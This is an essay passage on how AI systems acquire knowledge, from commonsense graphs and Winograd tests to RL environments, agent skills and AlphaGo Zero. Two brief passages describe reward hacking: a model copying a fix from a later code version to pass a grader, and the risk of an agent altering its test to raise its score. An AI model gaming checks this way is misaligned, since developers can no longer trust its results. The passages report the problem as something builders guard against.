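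Prediction also produces false statements. When BERT completed a sentence about where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it gave Rome and Florence probabilities of about 0.17 each, Naples 0.15, and two other Italian cities a little less. It had evidently learned that he was Italian but not that he came from Florence. Spreading the probability like this is the right way to reduce the loss, but a chatbot that has to name one city will often name the wrong one. When describing fictional characters, GPT-4o-mini even invented series of agents with consecutive numbers.

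The share of false facts fell from 19.5 per cent in the GPTKB made from GPT-4.1 to 2 per cent in the one made from GPT-5.1, although the method changed as well as the model. A false fact is also harder to trace than a bad rule in MYCIN. Hu and colleagues attach no sources to the entries in GPTKB 2.0, so anyone checking one has to look for evidence elsewhere. A model's answers to the same question can also vary. When the group asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, about half the answers contained some 21 facts and a third contained about 38.

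### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers had tried for 70 years to build their own understanding into programs. He said this helped at first and pleased the researchers, but general methods that could use more computing power had always worked better in the long run. These methods were search and learning, and his examples came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wanted machines that could make discoveries as people do, and thought that building in what people had already discovered made it harder to see how discovery is done.

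Language models seem to support the essay's argument strongly. They use one simple objective, improve with more computing power, and have overtaken systems that linguists and knowledge engineers had worked on for decades. Many of their developers cite the essay as their guide.

Sutton himself disagrees. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he accepted that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He argued that they learn to imitate what people say, and don't learn from experience what happens when they act. He also argued that they have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback on whether an answer was right. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of researchers relying on human knowledge and being surpassed.

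Patel replied that imitation could give a system the knowledge to start learning from experience. Shortly afterwards, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has equipped them, and that pretraining is a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, thinks logical representations were sound but lost because people had to write them by hand. Language models can now do the writing. In his system, a language model resolves the ambiguities in a sentence and a hand-designed grammar then turns it into logic, a step that Cyc never managed reliably. The grammar handled all 33 of his test sentences, which are far too few to show that it would work on an encyclopedia.

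Part of the disagreement about Sutton's view comes from treating skills and facts as the same kind of knowledge. Go supports his view well, because AlphaGo learned from human games and AlphaGo Zero then surpassed it without them. A program can play Go against itself and check who won, and something similar may work for other skills where a computer can check the result. But practice can't teach a program when a university was founded or where Conti was born, so it has to get such facts from records that people kept.

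## Commonsense: curated collections against models trained on raw data

People record facts such as when a university was founded, but they rarely write down commonsense knowledge, such as the fact that a university won't fit in a suitcase. Commonsense therefore looked like the hardest kind of knowledge for a machine to learn from text, and Lenat's team chose to write it into Cyc by hand.

### What people leave out

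Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them, which they called reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times, although everyone breathes thousands of times a day. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Per mile travelled, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but motorcycle crashes appeared in the text less than half as often as plane crashes.

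Supporters of curated collections argued that raw text omits much commonsense knowledge. Writers leave out what readers already know, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also prefer interesting subjects to dull ones. Some knowledge, such as the fact that a solid object can't be in two places at once, hardly appears in text because children learn it by handling things before they can talk.

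This was a problem for programs such as NELL, which assigned more confidence to facts that turned up more often. Gordon and Van Durme looked at a similar program, Knext, which extracted general statements from text. It had found about 935,000 mentions of people having eyes, but only 1,568 of people having spleens. When people judged 480 of Knext's statements, they preferred those it had found twice to those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference.

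Hand-coding could introduce a bias of its own. Gordon and Van Durme quote Lenat's recollection that Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its knowledge base were famous.

### Asking people directly

Researchers can ask people to write down the common sense they might not record unprompted. In 1999 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers entered everyday facts in plain English. Within five years about 14,000 people had contributed some 700,000 sentences. The group turned these into ConceptNet, a network of short phrases joined by a few dozen kinds of link. One entry is (net, used for, catching fish). By 2017 ConceptNet had about 21 million links, largely because its builders had merged in dictionaries and other existing collections.

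The volunteers worked quickly because they needed no training in logic, but their entries were less precise. The one about nets, for example, doesn't record which nets it applies to or when the rule fails. Cyc's staff had spent much of their time working out such details.

ATOMIC (2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, focused on what people want, feel and do. Paid workers read short descriptions of events and wrote likely causes and consequences. For example, if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment. The first version had 877,000 entries covering 24,000 events. It could still include only situations that somebody had thought to describe.

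### COMET: training a model on the graph

Antoine Bosselut and colleagues built COMET in 2019 to get past that limit. They took an early GPT model, already pretrained on books, and trained it further on ATOMIC. The model learned to take an event and a relation, such as what X needed beforehand, and produce the text a worker had written. Training reduced the usual loss, −log p, on only the words of that text. Given a new event, COMET could then write entries that were not in the graph. A second version did the same for ConceptNet.

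Human judges accepted up to 77.5 per cent of COMET's first-choice entries for ATOMIC and 91.7 per cent for ConceptNet. The same network did noticeably worse without pretraining on ordinary books. So some of what COMET produced came from those books, and training on the knowledge graph partly taught it which kind of answer to give.

Later results support that reading. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on events from a newer version of ATOMIC. Judges accepted 45 per cent of its answers before it was trained on the graph and 81.5 per cent afterwards. The far larger GPT-3 reached 73 per cent with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Such examples can show a model what form an answer should take, but they can't supply much knowledge about thousands of other events.

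### A graph written by a model

West and colleagues then removed people from the writing altogether. They chose seven of ATOMIC's relations, such as what X wants after an event and what might prevent it, and had GPT-3 produce a graph in two steps:

1. They picked 100 good events from the human-written graph and put ten of them, chosen at random, into each prompt. GPT-3 continued the list. This produced 165,000 different events, against 6,200 in the human graph.
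2. For each event and relation, a smaller and cheaper GPT-3 model wrote ten inferences, following ten solved examples.

That makes about 11.5 million inferences, of which 6.46 million remained after the group removed duplicates and fragments. One entry is "X steals his grandfather's sword, so X is punished by his grandfather." The group estimated the cost at about $6,000. Their conservative estimate for the comparable part of the human-written graph was $40,000 for 609,000 entries.

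Three paid raters judged each sampled entry. They accepted 78.5 per cent of GPT-3's entries and 86.8 per cent of those written by people, so at this point GPT-3's collection was larger but lower in quality.

The group corrected this with a filter they called a critic. People marked 10,000 of GPT-3's entries as acceptable or not, and the group used 8,000 of these labels to train RoBERTa, a smaller language model, as a classifier. The classifier scored every entry, and the group discarded those below a chosen cut-off. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised the acceptance rate to 88.4 per cent, already higher than the human graph's.

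Some rejected entries made no sense in themselves, such as one about a fire in the bath. In others, the event and the inference each made sense alone but not together, as in "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". To catch these, the classifier had to compare the two. A version that could only judge them separately had an average precision of 87 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the full classifier and 79 per cent for random ranking.

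The table shows two stricter cut-offs. Its last column gives the share of GPT-2 XL's answers that judges accepted after the model was trained on each graph.

| Graph | Entries | Accepted by raters | Acceptable entries | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 609,000 | 86.8% | about 530,000 | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | about 5.1 million | 78.4% |
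| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | about 4.0 million | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | about 2.4 million | 87.5% |

The strict filter threw away slightly more acceptable entries than it kept. The group could afford this because GPT-3's entries cost about a tenth of a cent each, but it would have been far too expensive in a project like Cyc, where each assertion cost nearly $7. The group paid raters 17 cents a task, so if each task covered one entry, the 10,000 labels cost another $1,700. Including that expense, an acceptable entry cost about 0.3 cents in the strictly filtered graph, compared with 7.6 cents in the human-written one.

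The best small model also outperformed GPT-3, the source of its training data, by 14 points. GPT-3 had produced both good and bad entries, and the filter added information about which were good. People supplied that information through 10,000 yes-or-no judgements, which is much less work than writing 600,000 entries.

The seven relations compared cover only people's actions and motives, and West and colleagues left physical and temporal knowledge for later. The raters agreed with one another only moderately. They also judged whether an entry was plausible, a standard that statements such as "someone who starts running gets in shape" easily meet.

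### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Graph entries are easy to count but don't show whether a machine can use common sense. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of that in 2012, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. As Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, define it, a Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to something different in each. A well-known pair is:

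- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, and the two sentences share nearly all their words, so the designers hoped that only a machine that knew about containers could get both right. Good pairs are difficult to write. The original set had only 285 sentences, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

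The best program in the first contest, in 2016, got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing. Two years later, researchers at Google used language models, replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and choosing the sentence the models rated more probable. The method scored 64 per cent without any hand-coded knowledge. GPT-2 reached 71 per cent in 2019, and later that year a version of RoBERTa trained on similar puzzles reached 90 per cent. People had scored 92 per cent in a 2015 study.

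Kocijan and four colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, recounted the history of the challenge in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They accepted that large pretrained models, with further training on such puzzles, had beaten the test, but not that these models had common sense, partly because the puzzles had flaws.

One flaw was that a few words could give the answer away. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose "lions" because the word often appears near "predators". Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to remove such cues from WinoGrande (2019), a set of 44,000 puzzles written by paid workers. They trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of the puzzles and dropped those that the classifiers consistently got right. The best model at the time scored 79 per cent, against 94 per cent for people. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached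 87.5 per cent.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the scoring was also too lenient. A program that ignores the word that differs between two paired sentences will give the same answer to both, so it gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. When they counted only complete pairs and gave the models no training on such puzzles, popular models of the time did no better than chance. They concluded that most of the progress had come from training on the puzzles.

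Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models with published weights on both WinoGrande and a paraphrased version, and the models ranked rather differently on the two. The wording should have mattered less if both versions measured the same grasp of everyday situations. Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether scores on four commonsense benchmarks predicted performance on eight other tasks, after controlling for model size and general ability. The scores consistently predicted performance on two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a physical sequence of events is possible. They were much less reliable for the rest, and predicted performance on an emotion task and a sarcasm task poorly. All 23 models were older and smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so these results are mainly evidence about the tests.

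### How text gives common sense away

Language models did learn a good deal that people rarely state. Gordon and Van Durme had already suggested looking for such knowledge in what sentences imply. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. They proposed writing programs to look for such constructions. A language model has to predict the words in all of them, so it probably learns the assumptions behind them without anyone listing the constructions.

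The bias still affects what models learn. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models nearly always preferred a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent at telling likely events from unlikely ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours models gave for objects with those mentioned in text. The models did worst on objects whose colours people report misleadingly, and training on pictures as well as text reduced the problem but did not remove it.

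People who depend on language for such facts make similar mistakes. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites a study in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched the poor information in sighted people's writing. But *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) cites evidence that text-trained models still acquire much perceptual knowledge. The early argument that common sense was missing from text was therefore too strong.

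### The critics' examples and newer models

Davis and Marcus published a list of GPT-3's failures in 2020. In one, they described a thirsty person with a cold who has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In a 2023 talk, Yejin Choi, whose group had built ATOMIC, COMET and WinoGrande, gave examples from GPT-4. Asked how long 30 shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, it answered 30 hours. Critics of language models thought the models were reproducing patterns without understanding the situation, while supporters thought larger models would fix the errors.

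Newer models answer those questions correctly, but the questions may have been in their training data, so new ones are a better test. SimpleBench has 213 questions, each with six options, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. They require a grasp of space, time or social behaviour, and many contain a trick. On SimpleBench's leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, about the same as guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent in November 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* later reported a score of 81.9 per cent for Claude Fable, just below the human average of 83.7. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had passed that average with 86.6 per cent, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

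The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, it could easily be off by five points either way, so the leading models are roughly level with these people, not clearly ahead. Even so, the title of SimpleBench's page is out of date.

Other trick questions continued to fool models for longer. In early 2026 Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. When each model was asked ten times, only five chose driving every time. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models by the same company, Opper, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

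The models' explanations suggest that they had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking there and then driving the car through. Adding "a car must be at the car wash to be washed" to a knowledge base would therefore not have fixed the error. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 28.5 per cent also chose walking.

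For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 such questions in 20 categories and put each to eight models ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o got 39.7. The models averaged 95 per cent on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because textbooks are full of them, and 40 per cent on questions like the one about the car wash. Giving a model more time to reason added only about three points overall and lowered scores in some categories.

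Tang had no formal human baseline, and some of the expected answers are debatable. One question is whether to google the problem or phone the provider when the internet is down. Googling is marked wrong, although many people would do it on their phones. Every model always got the same three questions wrong, which might mean that the questions were at fault.

The leading models of late 2026 rarely fail such simple tasks on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) collected 544 elementary prompts in families of four variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single tries right, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI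 the Easiest Questions*. A model that erred independently on 3 per cent of tries would get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time.

Across the 18 models tested, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. One prompt was to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. A model that miscounts them has misread the picture, and more facts about coffee would not help it.

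The critics were right that early models often failed to apply what they had learned, and inconsistency remains a weakness. They also expected that fixing it would require building in explicit knowledge and reasoning, but the models improved without ConceptNet or ATOMIC becoming a central part of them.

### What the curated collections are still for

For a time, language models did better with a knowledge graph. In 2021 Michihiro Yasunaga and colleagues at Stanford built QA-GNN, which looked up ConceptNet's links between the words in a question and the words in each possible answer. On the CommonsenseQA test, this raised the score of the language model RoBERTa from 72 to 76 per cent. But a model with about 30 times as many weights scored 79 per cent without the graph. The test also favoured ConceptNet, because its questions were written from ConceptNet's entries.

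Writing tests has been one of the more durable uses of curated commonsense collections. Social IQA, a set of questions about motives and reactions, started from events in ATOMIC, and Gevers and Daelemans still included it among their benchmarks in 2026. A graph like ATOMIC helps test writers cover many kinds of situation, but the 2026 results show that a good score on such a test may not carry over to similar tasks.

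The other remaining use is in systems whose reasoning someone has to check. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) proposes a program that reasons from explicit rules and can show each step and detect contradictions, and its examples include a chatbot. An auditor can read the rule behind a bad answer and change it, as MYCIN's engineers could. People have to write or at least approve those rules, so the manual work returns, but only for the narrow subject the chatbot covers.

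## The human input that training still needs

Language models learned much of their common sense from text that people had written for other purposes. Developers still depend on a supply of such text and now also pay specialists for knowledge it leaves out. Pretraining may therefore have moved the knowledge acquisition bottleneck instead of removing it.

### How long the text will last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when developers might have used all of it. They revised their figures in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is

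250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. A simulation across their whole range gave a middle estimate of 510 trillion, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

A lot of web text is of little use for training. Judging from experiments with filters, Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it without losing much performance. Developers can also train on good text several times, which at best is like having about five times as much. After adjusting for quality and repetition, the researchers put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

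The largest training sets of 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate the training set matches the stock when

10 trillion × 2.4^t = 300 trillion,

which gives t = 3.9 years, or roughly 2028. The full model also lets the stock grow and limits how fast companies can add computing power. Its median date is 2028 too, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The growth rate looks reasonable. Epoch AI finds that training compute has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and the most efficient use of extra compute is to increase the text by its square root, which is 2.2-fold.

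This forecast extrapolates past trends, and an earlier version proved too pessimistic. Fortune (2024) reported that the earlier version expected high-quality text to run out in 2026, but developers then found ways to get more out of the same data. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have already exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both men and rejects the idea. Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the published numbers, since Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock. But OpenAI and Google did not publish the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close the leading companies are to using all the available text.

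If training sets keep growing at this rate, ten times as much text would last only another 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the date by about a year and a half, but this would gravely harm privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers expected developers to get around the shortage in other ways, such as using data more efficiently or having models generate it.

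### How specialists supply knowledge

Specialists now contribute to training in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the job the specialist has to do.

Demonstrations take the most work. A tax adviser, for example, writes a good answer to a client's question, and the model trains to predict that answer token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining.

Comparisons are quicker, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. The model writes two answers, A and B, and the specialist picks the better. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring A is

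P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the specialist chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so training moves the scores towards people's choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read, and developers train the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, with about 40 contractors. The training data included about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with ranked answers. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

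A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 7 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and 3 for asking when the pain began, and take off 5 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the drug would score 2 out of 10. A language model usually marks the answers. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations. Developers can also use rubrics to score a model's answers during training.

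Specialists also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, and runs in an environment such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a hotel booking site. For example, the instruction might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a correct table.

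### The market for practice tasks

In early 2026 Barber and Denain described this market in Epoch AI's newsletter, using answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

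SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It put the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service.

Some of this money pays for highly paid specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, the usual price of a task would pay for one to thirteen hours of work if the seller took no margin.

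Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. That is five times what Cyc cost over four decades. But a billion dollars would have covered only about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which totaled nearly $10 billion according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

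The gap is much narrower for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 each time a developer trains on the task, or $2,400 for five uses. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for good tasks. It sells tasks, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but under its assumptions a developer who saved $500 on a task that teaches the wrong thing could waste $2,400 of compute.

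### Compared with the knowledge engineer's interview

Feigenbaum's experts knew more than they could say, and so do the people who write rubrics and tasks. Both groups rely on concrete cases to bring out that knowledge, and their work needs a lot of debugging. PUFF's rules led logically to wrong diagnoses, and graders give full marks to work that a specialist would reject. For example, a model asked to fix a program may find the finished repair in a later version of the code and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered protection against such cheating the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it took "many many iterations".

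Finding experts seems to be less of a problem than it was. Another founder said the hard part was managing experts and checking their work. For instance, buyers have to make sure that contractors aren't using a language model to do the job.

The specialist no longer has to explain how to reach the answer. PUFF's physiologist had to supply the thresholds in Rule 31, whereas someone who writes a rubric only describes a good result, and the model learns to produce it through training. A rule applies only to cases that meet its conditions, but training on a rubric changes weights the model also uses for other tasks. A rubric that rewards asking about symptoms before suggesting a treatment may therefore improve answers about diseases it never mentions, and mistakes in a rubric can spread in the same way.

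Tasks also become less useful as a model masters them. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because training relies on differences between its attempts. Developers therefore want tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one interviewee suggested discarding them at about 70 per cent. XCON's staff had to revise rules because the products changed, whereas specialists have to keep writing harder tasks because the model improves. These tasks may eventually exceed what the specialists can do or check themselves.

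### Skills written for agents

People also write down knowledge for models to read while the models work. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent opens when a task requires it. It resembles an expert system's knowledge base but is written in ordinary language. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million public skills, up from 37,000 in January 2026. The main file of a typical skill is about a thousand words long.

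Li and colleagues tested agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. A program checked every result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. On a task to find rivers at risk of flooding, agents without the skill improvised their statistics and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. With the skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method and explained how to run it, they passed 68.5 per cent of the time.

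Skills helped most in natural science, by 29 points. They helped least in mathematics and software, by 10 to 12 points, probably because models had already learned more about those subjects in pretraining. On 13 tasks, skills made agents slightly worse, for instance by leading them to use a needlessly complicated method.

These averages overstate how much skills help in general, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose their skills from the best quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the gains shrank when agents had to pick the right skills from a large collection.

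For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own skills before a fresh copy attempted the task. All three did worse than with no skill. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later let a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, test the skills it wrote. An agent tried the task with a draft skill, worked out from the record why it had failed, revised the skill and tried again, while a separate reviewer rejected empty changes.

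| Model | Study | No skill | Model-written, untested | Chosen by people | Model-written, tested and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Li and colleagues | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | Tao and colleagues | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

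The poor results for untested skills are partly due to the set-up. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill. But some skills also presented errors as fact. In one task, which was to calculate the mass of a scanned object, the model-written skill gave the measurements as millimetres, whereas the human-written skill included a warning against assuming this. The agent's answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's makers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the official answer had also depended on an unstated convention.

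Tested skills did better than human ones overall, but not in every field. With GPT-6 Luna, they scored 92 per cent in mathematics against 40 for human skills, and they also led in software. Human skills led in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. *SkillEvolver* (2026), which used an earlier version of this approach, found that human skills still did better on 21 of 83 tasks, typically those with a specialised language or convention. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) reports a larger lead for revised skills, which scored 74.9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro against 60.1 for the curated ones. The benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, though, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

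### What only the expert knew

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what human-written skills contribute. They told six models to find problems in expert skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without testing the skills on any task. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7 points after the first rewrite and by 15 after the last.

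They also had each model write ten skills on the same subject without seeing the expert's. A piece of the expert's advice survived the thirty rewrites 84 per cent of the time if all ten contained it, but only 23 per cent if none did. The models were replacing the expert's knowledge with what they would have written anyway. Putting back the lost advice that was missing from all ten restored most of the lost performance on SkillsBench, about twice as much as putting back the rest of the lost advice.

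Notes about software projects fit the same pattern. Many programmers keep a file called AGENTS.md, which describes a project to the agents that work on it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Compared with working without notes, agents solved 2.4 per cent more tasks with the programmers' own notes, which could easily be chance, and 2 per cent fewer with notes written by a model. Both kinds raised costs, the model's notes by over 20 per cent. Descriptions of the project's organisation did not help, presumably because agents could read the code. Gloaguen and colleagues recommended writing down only what an agent could not find in the code, such as an unusual convention.

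### The old bottleneck or greater leverage

One argument that the old bottleneck remains comes from the flood task. The agents had general ability but failed until a person supplied a specialist's procedure, much as DENDRAL failed on families of molecules for which it had no rules. Guo and colleagues' models could not keep such knowledge intact, let alone replace it. Developers also constantly need harder tasks, and the need to check specialists' work limits how fast they can add them.

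An hour of human work now achieves much more than it did when people wrote rules by hand. Forty contractors changed how InstructGPT answered all kinds of requests, whereas the 55 rules in the expert system PUFF diagnosed only lung disease. A thousand words of advice can also be enough to guide a model, because it has already learned most of what a knowledge engineer would once have had to write in.

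Models are taking over some of the remaining work too. Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent write the task descriptions and most of the tests for their benchmark, then reviewed them by hand. Agents also find things out by experiment. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) studied 29,260 records of coding agents at work and found that a quarter of the lines of code the agents wrote were probes, meant to be run once to answer a question. One agent created a channel in the messaging app Telegram, looked at the reply, and wrote a program to read such replies, so nobody had to describe the format.

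The skill experiments suggest that each view is partly right. Models lost expert knowledge when they rewrote skills without testing them, but when they could test, their skills beat human-written ones on average. Tao and colleagues' method succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts at 19 tasks that agents had failed both on their own and with human-written skills. However, the method needed a reliable automatic check, and people had written the checks. The designers also kept the scoring out of the agent's reach so that it could not raise its score by changing the test.

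The sceptic's second premise is much weaker where a model's work can be checked well, because the model can find the missing procedure by trial and error. The premise holds better for conventions that exist only in an organisation's habits, and for work whose quality is hard to score. Lambert (2026) points out in *Lossy self-improvement* that users do not always find a model more productive when it is more accurate in tests. People still have to notice when this happens and decide what the next test should measure.

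## Learning from checked results instead of human examples

GPT-6 Luna could improve the skills it wrote because a program checked every attempt. With such a check, a system can learn answers that nobody supplied, by trying things and becoming more likely to repeat what worked. Board games are the clearest example because the rules determine who has won.

### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. AlphaGo had first trained on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, list everything they gave it. It had the rules, including how to score a finished game, and a network suited to a 19 × 19 grid. Its training also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes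 nothing important.

The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a number v, between −1 and 1, that predicts who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which follow promising lines of play and use the network to judge where they lead. Moves that turn out well get more simulations. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search ends up spending 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The search's own probability for the move, π, is then 0.6, and training pulls the network's 0.1 towards that. The result of the game supplies another target, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss for one position is

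(z − v)² − (sum over all moves of π log p).

Within a single game, a better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets, forming a self-improvement loop.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This result does not show how much difference it made to train without human games, because the new program also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

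Silver and colleagues therefore trained an identical network on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day. After a longer, 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same kind of network and training method but started from human games and had some hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, but eventually chose previously unknown variations over them.

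By Dietterich's test, AlphaGo Zero acquired no knowledge, because the rules of Go already determine the best move and a program with unlimited computing time would find it. The sceptic expected this kind of inference to stop producing new results. But from about a page of rules, AlphaGo Zero learned more about how to play Go well than people had in thousands of years of play.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

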